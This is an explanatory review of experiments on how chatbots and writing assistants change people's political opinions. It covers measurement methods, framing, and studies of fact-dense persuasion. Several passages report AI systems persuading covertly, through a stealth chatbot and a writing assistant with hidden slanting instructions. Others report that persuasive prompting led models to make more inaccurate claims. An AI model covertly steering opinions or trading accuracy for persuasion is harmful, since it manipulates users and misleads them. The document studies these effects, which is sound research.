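# How AI systems change what people believe: measuring explicit argument and subtle framing

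## Persuasion, framing and how a change of opinion is measured

Research on AI persuasion examines how systems that generate text, such as chatbots and writing assistants, change what people think. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting likely next words. Estimates of the share of US adults who have already used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the pollster asks, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the CITP Blog, run by a Princeton University research centre. The field takes much of its vocabulary from older work on public opinion, and its main method is the randomised experiment.

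### Belief, attitude and stated opinion

A belief is what a person takes to be true, for example that the authorities are hiding who was behind an assassination attempt. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, such as denser housing in their neighbourhood. People who share a belief can have different attitudes, as when neighbours agree that new flats would lower rents but disagree about whether to build them.

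Researchers usually measure belief in a claim or support for a policy on a numerical scale. In the experiments described in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, participants rated their confidence in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used the same range to measure support for denser housing. These ratings measure stated opinions, which may differ from what people privately think and may not predict what they do. Orchinik and Rand went slightly beyond stated opinions by also having participants choose whether a $100 donation should go to an organisation opposed to gentrification or one in favour of zoning reform.

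### Explicit argument and framing

Explicit argument influences people by stating reasons and evidence for a position. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. If a chatbot tells a user that rent control reduces the supply of flats, and cites a study, the user can look up the study, think of a counterexample or reject the claim. A false statistic offered as a reason still counts as part of an explicit argument, because the term describes the form of the influence, not its quality. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define the narrower term "rational persuasion", which requires relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

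Framing works through word choice, emphasis or selection, without arguing for any position. In the best-known demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. For 152 students, the outcomes were described as lives saved. The first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

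Saving 200 out of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400, and the two gambles are also identical. On average, every option leaves 200 people alive. Yet 72% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and only 22% when they were described as deaths, although nobody had given the students a reason to prefer either programme. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to how people treat risk, which they tend to avoid when thinking about gains and accept when thinking about losses.

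The disease problem is an unusually pure case of framing, because its two versions are logically equivalent. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls this equivalency framing and gives the example of an economy with 95% employment or 5% unemployment. He contrasts it with emphasis framing, in which a speaker draws attention to some relevant considerations and leaves others in the background. For example, Americans tended to support government spending on the poor when the question described it as a way to help poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when the question described it as a cause of higher taxes. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they contain different information.

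This difference affects how to judge a change of opinion. Someone who reverses a preference because the wording changed from "saved" to "die" has learned nothing that could justify the reversal, while someone who hears about taxes for the first time may have. Druckman concluded that, apart from some isolated cases, citizens use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way.

Slant in a chatbot's answers is more likely to involve emphasis framing than strict equivalence framing. For the audit on CITP Blog, 160 ChatGPT users in five states put election questions to their own accounts shortly before the 2026 midterms, with the system's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Two AI judges rated the answers for partisan slant. They found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, but the answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party when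 memory was on. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources, and traced the slant to what the answers emphasised. The audit measured only the answers, so it doesn't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

There is no sharp line between emphasis and argument. A summary that lists five drawbacks of a policy and one benefit makes no recommendation, but it still gives the reader five reasons against it. A workable test is to count a text as argument if it states a position and presents reasons as support for it.

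### Whether the aim is hidden

Arguments and framing are each used sometimes with an open purpose and sometimes with a hidden one.

An argument's aim can be stated openly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed some participants a card before the chat, telling them that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. The card also reproduced the chatbot's instructions word for word, including the policy stance it would defend.

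A persuader can also hide the aim of an argument, which is called stealth persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that looked like an ordinary assistant. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally in conversation, the chatbot argued against the participant's existing view of it.

Election campaigns commonly use framing with an open aim. Druckman describes a candidate who talks mainly about the economy, which may lead voters to judge all the candidates on their economic policies. Voters know that the candidate wants their support, and the influence comes from the choice of subject.

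The standard example of framing with a hidden aim is an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. Participants wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. When they paused, a writing assistant suggested continuations in grey text, which they could accept word by word. The researchers had instructed the model to favour one side, and participants were not shown this instruction.

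Some of these suggestions contained reasons, so this is a less pure example of wording than the disease problem. It still belongs with wording because the assistant supplied text for the participants' own posts and never presented an argument to them. Jakesch and colleagues use the term latent persuasion for opinion change that occurs because a model produces some views more often than others. They point out that a model may favor some views by accident, so there may be no aim to hide. A hidden aim also doesn't settle whether an influence is manipulation, since scholars disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert.

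Experiments are easier to interpret when the form of persuasion is considered separately from whether its aim is concealed. Kalla also included a group that used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. This group differed from the stealth group both in whether the aim was visible and in how concentrated the argument was, so a difference in their results cannot be attributed to concealment alone. *Just the Facts* (2026) makes a tighter comparison because it changes what participants know about the argument's purpose while keeping the argument much the same. An AI system argued against participants' conspiracy beliefs, and the researchers told one group in advance that it would try to persuade them.

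### The basic experiment

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot about rent control and afterwards rates her support for it at 60 out of 100. The chatbot's effect on her is the difference between 60 and the rating she would have given at that moment without the conversation. Nobody can observe that second rating, because we can never see both outcomes for the same person (*Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects*, 2022). Researchers therefore estimate the average effect instead, by comparing many people who had the conversation with many similar people who did not.

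Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used the usual sequence with almost 77,000 UK adults. Participants first rated how far they agreed with statements on a political issue, which is the baseline question. Chance then decided who went into which group. People in the treatment group exchanged between two and ten messages with a language model under instructions to persuade them of a particular stance, while people in the control group had no persuasive conversation. At the end everybody answered the opinion questions again. The treatment effect is a subtraction:

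*effect = mean final answer in the treatment group − mean final answer in the control group*

This subtraction is meaningful because participants are assigned to groups at random. If they could choose, those who agreed to argue with a chatbot about rent control might be more curious, or less settled in their views, than those who declined. Random assignment tends to even out such differences between large groups, including differences nobody thought to measure.

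Comparing each person's answers before and after a conversation is not enough to measure persuasion, because answers change for many reasons. News may break, or a participant may think harder about the question the second time, or guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly (a demand effect). Using a chatbot can also change answers, whatever the conversation is about. *DeliberationBench* (2026) covered twelve topics, six of them about relations between people and AI chatbots. The researchers reasoned that any conversation with a chatbot might shift views on those six, so they had the control group chat with the AI system about travel. That way both groups used the chatbot, but only one discussed the topic being studied.

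Extreme answers also tend to drift back towards the middle when people are asked again. Someone whose usual answer is about 70 may answer 80 once, then probably land closer to 70 the next time, even if nothing has persuaded him. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI system argued downwards with people who had started above 60 and upwards with people who had started below 40, so drift alone would have moved their answers in the same direction. Participants who saw no warning about AI persuasion moved by an average of 8.42 points. Orchinik and Rand do not treat that number as a clean estimate of persuasion, but they do trust the comparison between participants who saw a warning and those who did not, because participants were randomly assigned to the two groups.

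Their control group also talked to the persuasive chatbot but did not get the warning. The choice of control group determines what a result means. The experiments in the New Atlas article had two comparison groups. One read a fact sheet about the event, and the other talked to the AI system about whether cats or dogs make better companions. Comparing the debunking chatbot with the cats-or-dogs chat shows its total effect, while comparing it with the fact sheet shows what it adds to written information. Jakesch and colleagues had their control group write without any assistant, so that group lacked both the slant and the tool. They also tested assistants slanted in opposite directions, which let them check whether opinions followed the slant.

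They also did not ask participants for their opinions before the writing task, since stating a view might have committed them to it. With random assignment, researchers can measure the effect by comparing the groups' final answers alone. A baseline question mainly adds precision, because it lets researchers subtract some of the differences that existed between participants beforehand.

Randomly assigned groups can stop being comparable if people drop out. In Orchinik and Rand's second study, 7.9% of participants who saw no warning dropped out after assignment, compared with 11.6% of those who saw the most specific warning. If the people who quit were those most annoyed by being told what to think, the remaining groups would no longer be alike. The researchers repeated their analysis without the most specific warning and got nearly the same result.

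### From points to standard deviations

Suppose a thousand people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and a computer assigns half of them to a persuasive chatbot and half to a chat about travel. Both groups start with a mean of 47. At the end, the travel group has a mean of 50 and the persuasion group a mean of 60. The persuasion group rose 13 points, but the travel group rose 3 points without any persuasion, so the treatment effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points, not 13.

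Whether 10 points is a lot depends on how widely people differ to begin with. The standard deviation describes this spread; it is, roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the mean. If it is 28 points here, then

*d = 10 / 28 = 0.36*

and the effect is 0.36 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell-shaped curve, about 64% of the persuasion group now sit above the mean of the travel group, where 50% would do so without an effect. The same 10 points would give d = 0.5 on a question with a standard deviation of 20, and d = 0.25 on one with a standard deviation of 40.

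Dividing a shift in opinion by the standard deviation allows comparison across scales. Jakesch and colleagues scored the posts that participants wrote from −1 (social media is bad for society) to 1 (it is good). The slanted assistant shifted the average score by 0.29, and the standard deviation was 0.58, so d = 0.5. This is a larger effect than the 10-point shift, even though 0.29 is the smaller number.

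Researchers don't all divide by the same quantity when they convert points to d. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) divides by the spread of answers before the conversation. Other researchers might divide by the spread of individual changes, which is often smaller and so produces a larger d. In the invented example, if first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of about 18 points, and the same 10-point effect becomes 0.56. A d value also doesn't show whether researchers subtracted the change in a control group. *Just the Facts* reports falls in conspiracy belief of 9.10 and 11.62 points as d values of 0.46 and 0.57, and both are raw changes from before to after.

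Kalla reports that the openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a two-option policy question, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved them by 0.034, or 1 point. The 21 points are the share of people who end up on the other side, so they can't be compared directly with the 10 points in the invented example, which are a distance along a scale. How many people switch sides depends on how many started near the dividing line.

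Every such estimate also has sampling error, which researchers usually express as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. The invented effect of 10 points has an interval of roughly 6.5 to 13.5 with 500 people in each group, but about −1 to 21 with 50. The second interval includes zero, so researchers could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect.

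### What an average can hide

An average effect of 10 points can occur even if nobody moved by 10 points. *Causal quartets* (2023) shows this with graphs that have the same average effect but very different individual effects. The effect may be the same for everyone, vary slightly, vary widely, or be zero for most people and large for a few. Three invented groups of ten people illustrate the problem.

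| Pattern | Effect on each person | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves alike | ten people: +10 | +10 |
| A few large changes | two people: +50; eight people: 0 | +10 |
| Opposite movements | five people: +30; five people: −10 | +10 |

These situations differ in practice. A uniform shift of 10 points may leave most people on the side where they started. A shift of 50 points turns an opponent into a supporter, and if this happens to two people in ten, it would be useful to know which two. In the last group, the chatbot moved half of its audience away from the position it was defending.

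Opposite changes of opinion can also cancel out completely when they are averaged. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, measured opinions on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). One condition moved opinions by −0.96 relative to the control group and another by +0.38. Pooling the two, with groups of equal size, would give −0.29, a smaller effect than in either condition. Orchinik and Rand avoid this problem by replacing each answer with 100 minus that answer where the chatbot argued against a statement, so that movement towards the chatbot's position always counts as positive. Even after this recoding, people who react against the chatbot still offset those it convinced.

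Researchers can't observe the effect on any one person, so they have to look indirectly for differences in effect between people. They can compare average effects between subgroups, such as people with high and low trust in chatbots, if they measured that trait beforehand. They can also check whether final answers are more spread out in the treatment group than in the control group, which suggests that the effect differed from person to person. A lack of extra spread is weaker evidence that the effect was uniform, because answers can end up closer together if the people who moved most started far below the rest.

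## The view that explicit argument has the largest effect

Several researchers hold that AI systems change opinions mainly by giving people reasons, and that they do this well because they can supply many reasons quickly. Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt, Ben Tappin, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and Thomas Costello have developed this view in overlapping collaborations. An early paper by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), reported that people believed a conspiracy theory less after a chatbot argued with them about it, and that their belief was still lower two months later. The finding suggested that many believers in conspiracy theories, despite their reputation for ignoring evidence, had never met a detailed answer to their own reasons.

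The theory behind the view is roughly Bayesian. People start with an opinion and move in the direction that information points, and they move further when more of it is new to them. Theories of politically motivated reasoning predict instead that people protect the positions of their political group and resist facts that threaten them, so appeals to identity or values should persuade them more than facts do. Hackenburg and colleagues discuss this disagreement in their study of UK adults, published in *Science* in December 2025. If the informational account is right, telling a chatbot to persuade with facts should work better than telling it to use moral appeals. Tailoring the message to the individual should add little, because the same information moves most people the same way.

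### What made chatbots more persuasive

In the *Science* study, 19 language models argued for 707 political positions. On average, the treatment conditions moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale relative to the control group. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of chatting with a model. The GPT-4o message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* study had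 a much larger sample, which makes a difference of three points easier to detect. A nine-minute conversation has room for more material than a 200-word message, so part of its advantage may come from the amount of material rather than the interaction.

The researchers also varied the model. They measured size by effective compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model's initial training. Across all models, the best-fitting line was

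*gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)*

where C₁ and C₂ are the compute of two models. Ten times the compute therefore goes with 1.59 more points of persuasion, and a hundred times with about 3.2. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Vargiu and Nai summarise this by saying that bigger models were more persuasive. That holds best for open models to which the researchers gave identical conversational training. Among models that companies had refined by their own methods, the slope was only 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the researchers assume that the two are the same size.

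The two versions differ in their post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its initial training. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training to increase persuasion directly. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other method used a reward model, a separate program trained to predict how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Fine-tuning had almost no effect on persuasion, but selecting replies with the reward model made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o.

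To test personalisation, the researchers gave models each participant's starting attitude and written explanation of it. In later experiments they added nine further details, such as age and party affiliation. Personalisation increased persuasion slightly. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had earlier found no significant benefit from tailoring GPT-4 messages, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*.

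Finally, each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt called for plenty of facts and evidence, and others called for stories, appeals to the participant's moral values, or deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing. The information prompt did best, at 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic prompt, while moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than both. The informational theory predicts this order, though the results depend on how well these models carried out each strategy, and a human canvasser may be a more convincing listener than a chatbot.

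| Change in the *Science* study | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Ten times the compute, identical post-training | +1.83 |
| Reward model, companies' own models | +0.63 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not distinguishable from zero) |

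The researchers also estimated that conversations combining the most effective settings moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

### Counting claims and checking them

Hackenburg and colleagues define information density as the number of fact-checkable claims that an AI system makes in a conversation. For example, "rents in this city rose by 5% last year" would count even if it were false, but "rent control is unfair" would not.

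GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from 668,823 messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and gave a short justification with links to any sources it used. As a check, two professional fact-checkers counted and scored the claims in 198 messages. Their counts correlated with the model's at 0.87 and their accuracy scores at 0.84. These correlations are high, but all 198 messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, and the researchers chose them to range evenly from few claims to many and from inaccurate to accurate. Such a sample usually produces a higher correlation than a random one, in which most messages are similar.

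The prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the randomised conditions, and for 75% among companies' own models alone.

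The fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, meaning it scored them above 50. But this share fell where persuasion rose. The information prompt reduced it from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the two experiments that included it. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the most effective settings were combined, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

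This trade-off doesn't apply to every way of making a model more persuasive. Among the open models with identical conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations raised accuracy by almost 5 points and left persuasion unchanged. The methods that reduced accuracy were mainly asking for as many facts as possible and selecting replies by how persuasive they were predicted to be. Models asked for many facts may run out of true ones, although the study did not test that explanation.

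LSE's press release *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) states that the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. But the study's finding is about models and prompts, so it doesn't show whether a false argument persuades better than a true one. When Hackenburg and colleagues took the total number of claims into account, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information also did not significantly increase persuasion, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too small a change to show much about how persuasive falsehoods are. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* states below its headline that AI systems are equally persuasive when telling the truth or lying, which is more than this comparison can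 support.

### Elections and campaign advertisements

Opinions about presidential candidates should be harder to change than opinions about, say, public sector pay. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could change them in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

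The US effects were still modest. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee of an earlier version of the article mentioned shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Another referee pointed out that a supporter who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint.

Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The chatbot raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. The informational theory explains the contrast with the presidential race, since most Americans had heard a great deal about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris and much less about psychedelics. But party loyalties were also weaker on the ballot measure, so the theory of motivated reasoning predicts the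 same result.

In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had instructed the models to remain truthful (Nature Asia, 2025).

Comparisons between chatbots and advertisements are often indirect, because the figures for advertisements come from separate studies with different participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares the two in one experiment. The paper reports two studies with 19,145 US participants and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In August 2025, some participants chatted with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Others watched either a 30-to-60-second video advertisement in which a human advocate argued for the policy or a video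 unrelated to politics. The chatbots raised the share of participants who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the advertisement by 13.5.

In a second comparison, on the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used the result of an earlier study, reweighted to match the new participants. They estimated the advertisement's effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. This supports the immigration result, but the comparison was not randomized. The follow-up study in November 2025 tested newer models and included no advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8.

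Even in the immigration experiment, the chatbots and the advertisement differed in many ways. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns, far more than an advocate can say in a minute, and they could answer objections. The advertisement also made arguments, so the experiment shows that a long, interactive case has a larger effect than a short one, but not whether argument has a larger effect than other forms of influence.

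### Contests with debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with fairer opponents, skilled people who could also reply. They had both try to change strangers' minds about ten UK policy positions, without telling the strangers whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. All the chatbots used the information prompt from the *Science* study.

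The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The most persuasive could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect relative to control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
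| Laypeople selected in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had returned for a second study, and their row compares them only with the chatbots in that study. In two four-hour sessions, 43 debaters had practised against the AI system that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations, see how far each one had shifted the other person's view, and ask what the AI system would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but they were only 1 point more persuasive, which could have been due to chance. Across the first two studies, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

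The chatbots had an obvious advantage in speed. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater typed 54 words in about 95 seconds. In the second study, the researchers therefore added a condition in which the chatbots had to write short replies and wait before sending them. The models did not reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers reset the target each day:

*new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)*

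Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned sample collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 61 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 61) / 0.6, or about 44 words, which would bring its final average to 51.

Limiting the chatbots to human speed and length reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

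In another part of the project, AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did. The project included a follow-up five to ten months later, which found that most of the change in opinion had faded.

### Does information cause the change?

Conversations with more claims could show larger changes of opinion even if the claims did not cause them. For example, someone who is already open to persuasion may ask more questions and draw out more facts. The *Science* study avoids this problem by comparing randomly assigned prompts instead of individual conversations. But an instruction to use facts may also make replies longer, more confident or better organised. The figure of 0.30 points per claim measures the effect of a claim only if the prompts influence opinions solely through the number of claims.

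The study's own results suggest that models also persuade in ways other than making more claims. In the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Unless an extra claim persuades far more when a model makes few claims, the reward model must also have selected replies for some other quality.

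A referee raised a similar objection to Lin and colleagues' election experiments, which had found that using facts and evidence was associated with more persuasion. In the *Peer Review File*, the referee objected that observing which strategies a chatbot used is only correlational, and asked for an experiment that assigned strategies at random. The published research includes a condition that comes closer to this, in which the researchers prevented the chatbots from using facts and evidence. PsyPost reports that the chatbots' persuasive effect fell by more than half.

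Chen and colleagues doubt that barring a model from using facts isolates the effect of facts, because the restriction may also make the model worse at conversation in general. If a voter asks what a candidate's tax plan would cost and the chatbot cannot give a figure, it may seem evasive, and it would then be less persuasive both because it seems evasive and because the figure is missing.

Their own experiments challenge the view most directly. They randomly gave each model either a plain instruction to persuade or, in the August study, the exact information prompt from the *Science* study. Averaged across models, the information prompt had no advantage. On immigration in the August study, its effect was 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for the plain prompt. Results differed widely between models. The information prompt appeared to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose effect rose from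 17.4 to 20.3 points, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0.

The information prompt led models to cite more sources and numbers, according to another AI model's ratings of 4,790 conversations. For GPT-5, then, more evidence went with less persuasion. If recent models already use plenty of facts without being asked, that could explain a gain of zero, but not a fall by nearly half. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to take concrete steps, such as calling their state representative, and the information prompt may have displaced these useful appeals.

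Across these conversations, opinion change was almost unrelated to ratings for explicit evidence but strongly related to calls to action. However, a chatbot may suggest that someone call her representative only after she sounds convinced, in which case the change of opinion causes the call to action. The referee identified the same weakness in the election experiments. Chen and colleagues warn against reading these associations as causal and recommend experiments that assign strategies at random.

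The contests with debaters provide the best evidence for this view, because the researchers limited the chatbots' output without forbidding any kind of content. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants to rate their conversation partners. Under the limits, ratings for argument strength and for how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by 6 to 7. If the limits had mainly made the chatbots less pleasant to talk to, enjoyment ratings should have fallen more than the ratings for argument strength and learning.

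Still, the limits changed the number of words, the speed and the number of claims together. In a statistical model that included both words and claims, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. The difference between AI and human persuaders also disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims. Both results rely on statistical adjustment, which is weaker evidence than random assignment. A better test would fix the length and speed of replies and randomly vary how many claims they contain.

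Additional claims also seem to have diminishing returns. Going from about 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or roughly 0.17 points per added claim, which is little more than half the figure from the *Science* study. The models and issues differed, so the comparison is rough.

Even if claims do cause persuasion, they may not work by giving people reasons to weigh. Hackenburg and colleagues list three explanations that their data can't distinguish. Each claim may add a little weight, as the Bayesian account assumes. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without considering each one. In the last case, the chatbot still presents explicit arguments, but people aren't updating on their content.

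The evidence supports the conclusion that a large volume of substantive material makes many chatbots, though not all, more persuasive. It doesn't establish that explicit argument has the largest effect, because these experiments compared ways of arguing with one another and with advertisements that also argue, but never with slanted wording.

### Whether many claims inform or overwhelm

Critics can accept that a large number of claims persuades people but deny that this has much to do with reason. They can argue that someone who faces 37 claims in 15 minutes gives way because she can't answer them all. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may have left participants less opportunity to think of counterarguments, and that people may be overwhelmed by information and lose sight of what matters most.

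Participants had time to read the replies. The typical conversation in the first three contests had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which take about seven minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. That leaves about seven minutes for thinking and typing, which is far too little time to check 37 claims.

Defenders of the informational account can point out that participants said they learned more from the unrestricted chatbots and found their arguments stronger. People who felt overwhelmed by claims would be less likely to say this. AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). One would expect this if AI persuades by giving people new information, but people who know little are also easier to overwhelm.

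The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can feel informed without being informed. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' sense of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Participants seem to have responded to what sounded like information, and could not tell which parts were true.

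Whether this leaves people worse off depends on what the chatbot replaces. One referee in the *Peer Review File* suggested that readers might find the election results "mildly reassuring", because the chatbots were polite and fairly accurate, while cable news, social media posts and relatives' theories have well-known flaws. Someone who learns twenty true things and five false ones from a chatbot may be better informed than someone who watched a misleading advertisement.

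The comparison is less favourable if the alternative is a balanced source. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, argues that persuasion by evidence serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to defend one position. All 37 claims could be true and still give a distorted picture, because the model leaves out whatever favours the other side. A participant who updates sensibly on each claim will then end up further from the view she would hold after hearing both cases.

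## The view that suggested wording changes opinions unnoticed

Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman, Sterling Williams-Ceci and their colleagues think that AI systems can change opinions even without presenting an argument. A chatbot that defends a position gives its user a case to weigh, even if it is one-sided. A writing assistant suggests phrases, and accepting one takes less effort than composing a sentence. If most of the phrases support one side of an issue, people will express that side more often, and some may come to agree with it.

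The idea extends research on defaults. People are more likely to choose an option if its box on a form is already ticked, even though they are free to untick it. A writing assistant similarly leaves people free to express any opinion but makes some opinions quicker to type. However, Jakesch and colleagues point out that people can see a ticked box, while a model's tendency to suggest certain opinions may be invisible even to its developers. The tendency shows up only across many suggestions, and a person writing one email sees only a few.

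On this view, suggested wording changes what people write and what they think afterwards, and people don't notice. There is strong evidence that suggestions change writing and good evidence that they change survey answers. The evidence that people don't notice is harder to interpret.

### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 participants from the US write about social media in a reply of at least five sentences to a Reddit-style post. They randomly assigned 507 people to write without an assistant, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media and 491 to write with one that criticised it. They chose social media because it is easy to discuss and few people have entrenched views on it, so the results may not carry over to issues such as abortion.

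The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. When a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the editor sent the text so far to the model. A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the pause began. The letters appeared one at a time, with small random delays, as if somebody were typing, and the suggestion grew to at least two sentences if the participant kept waiting. Participants could accept words from the suggestion, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

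Before sending the participant's text to GPT-3, the software added a hidden instruction at the top to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. In early trials, when someone argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 continued that person's argument despite the instruction. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction, just before the participant's latest sentence, to write one more sentence on the assigned side. With both instructions in place, judges rated 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions as supporting the assigned side, compared with 62% when the model had to finish a sentence the participant had begun.

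The need for a second instruction counts against the idea that models persuade people by accident. A model with a mild, unintended preference might well have followed the writer's opinion instead of steering it, at least if that opinion was clear.

### From written opinions to survey answers

The researchers split the participants' posts into 9,223 sentences and recruited 500 people to judge whether each sentence argued that social media is good for society, bad for society, both or neither. When more than one judge labelled a sentence, they agreed 84% of the time.

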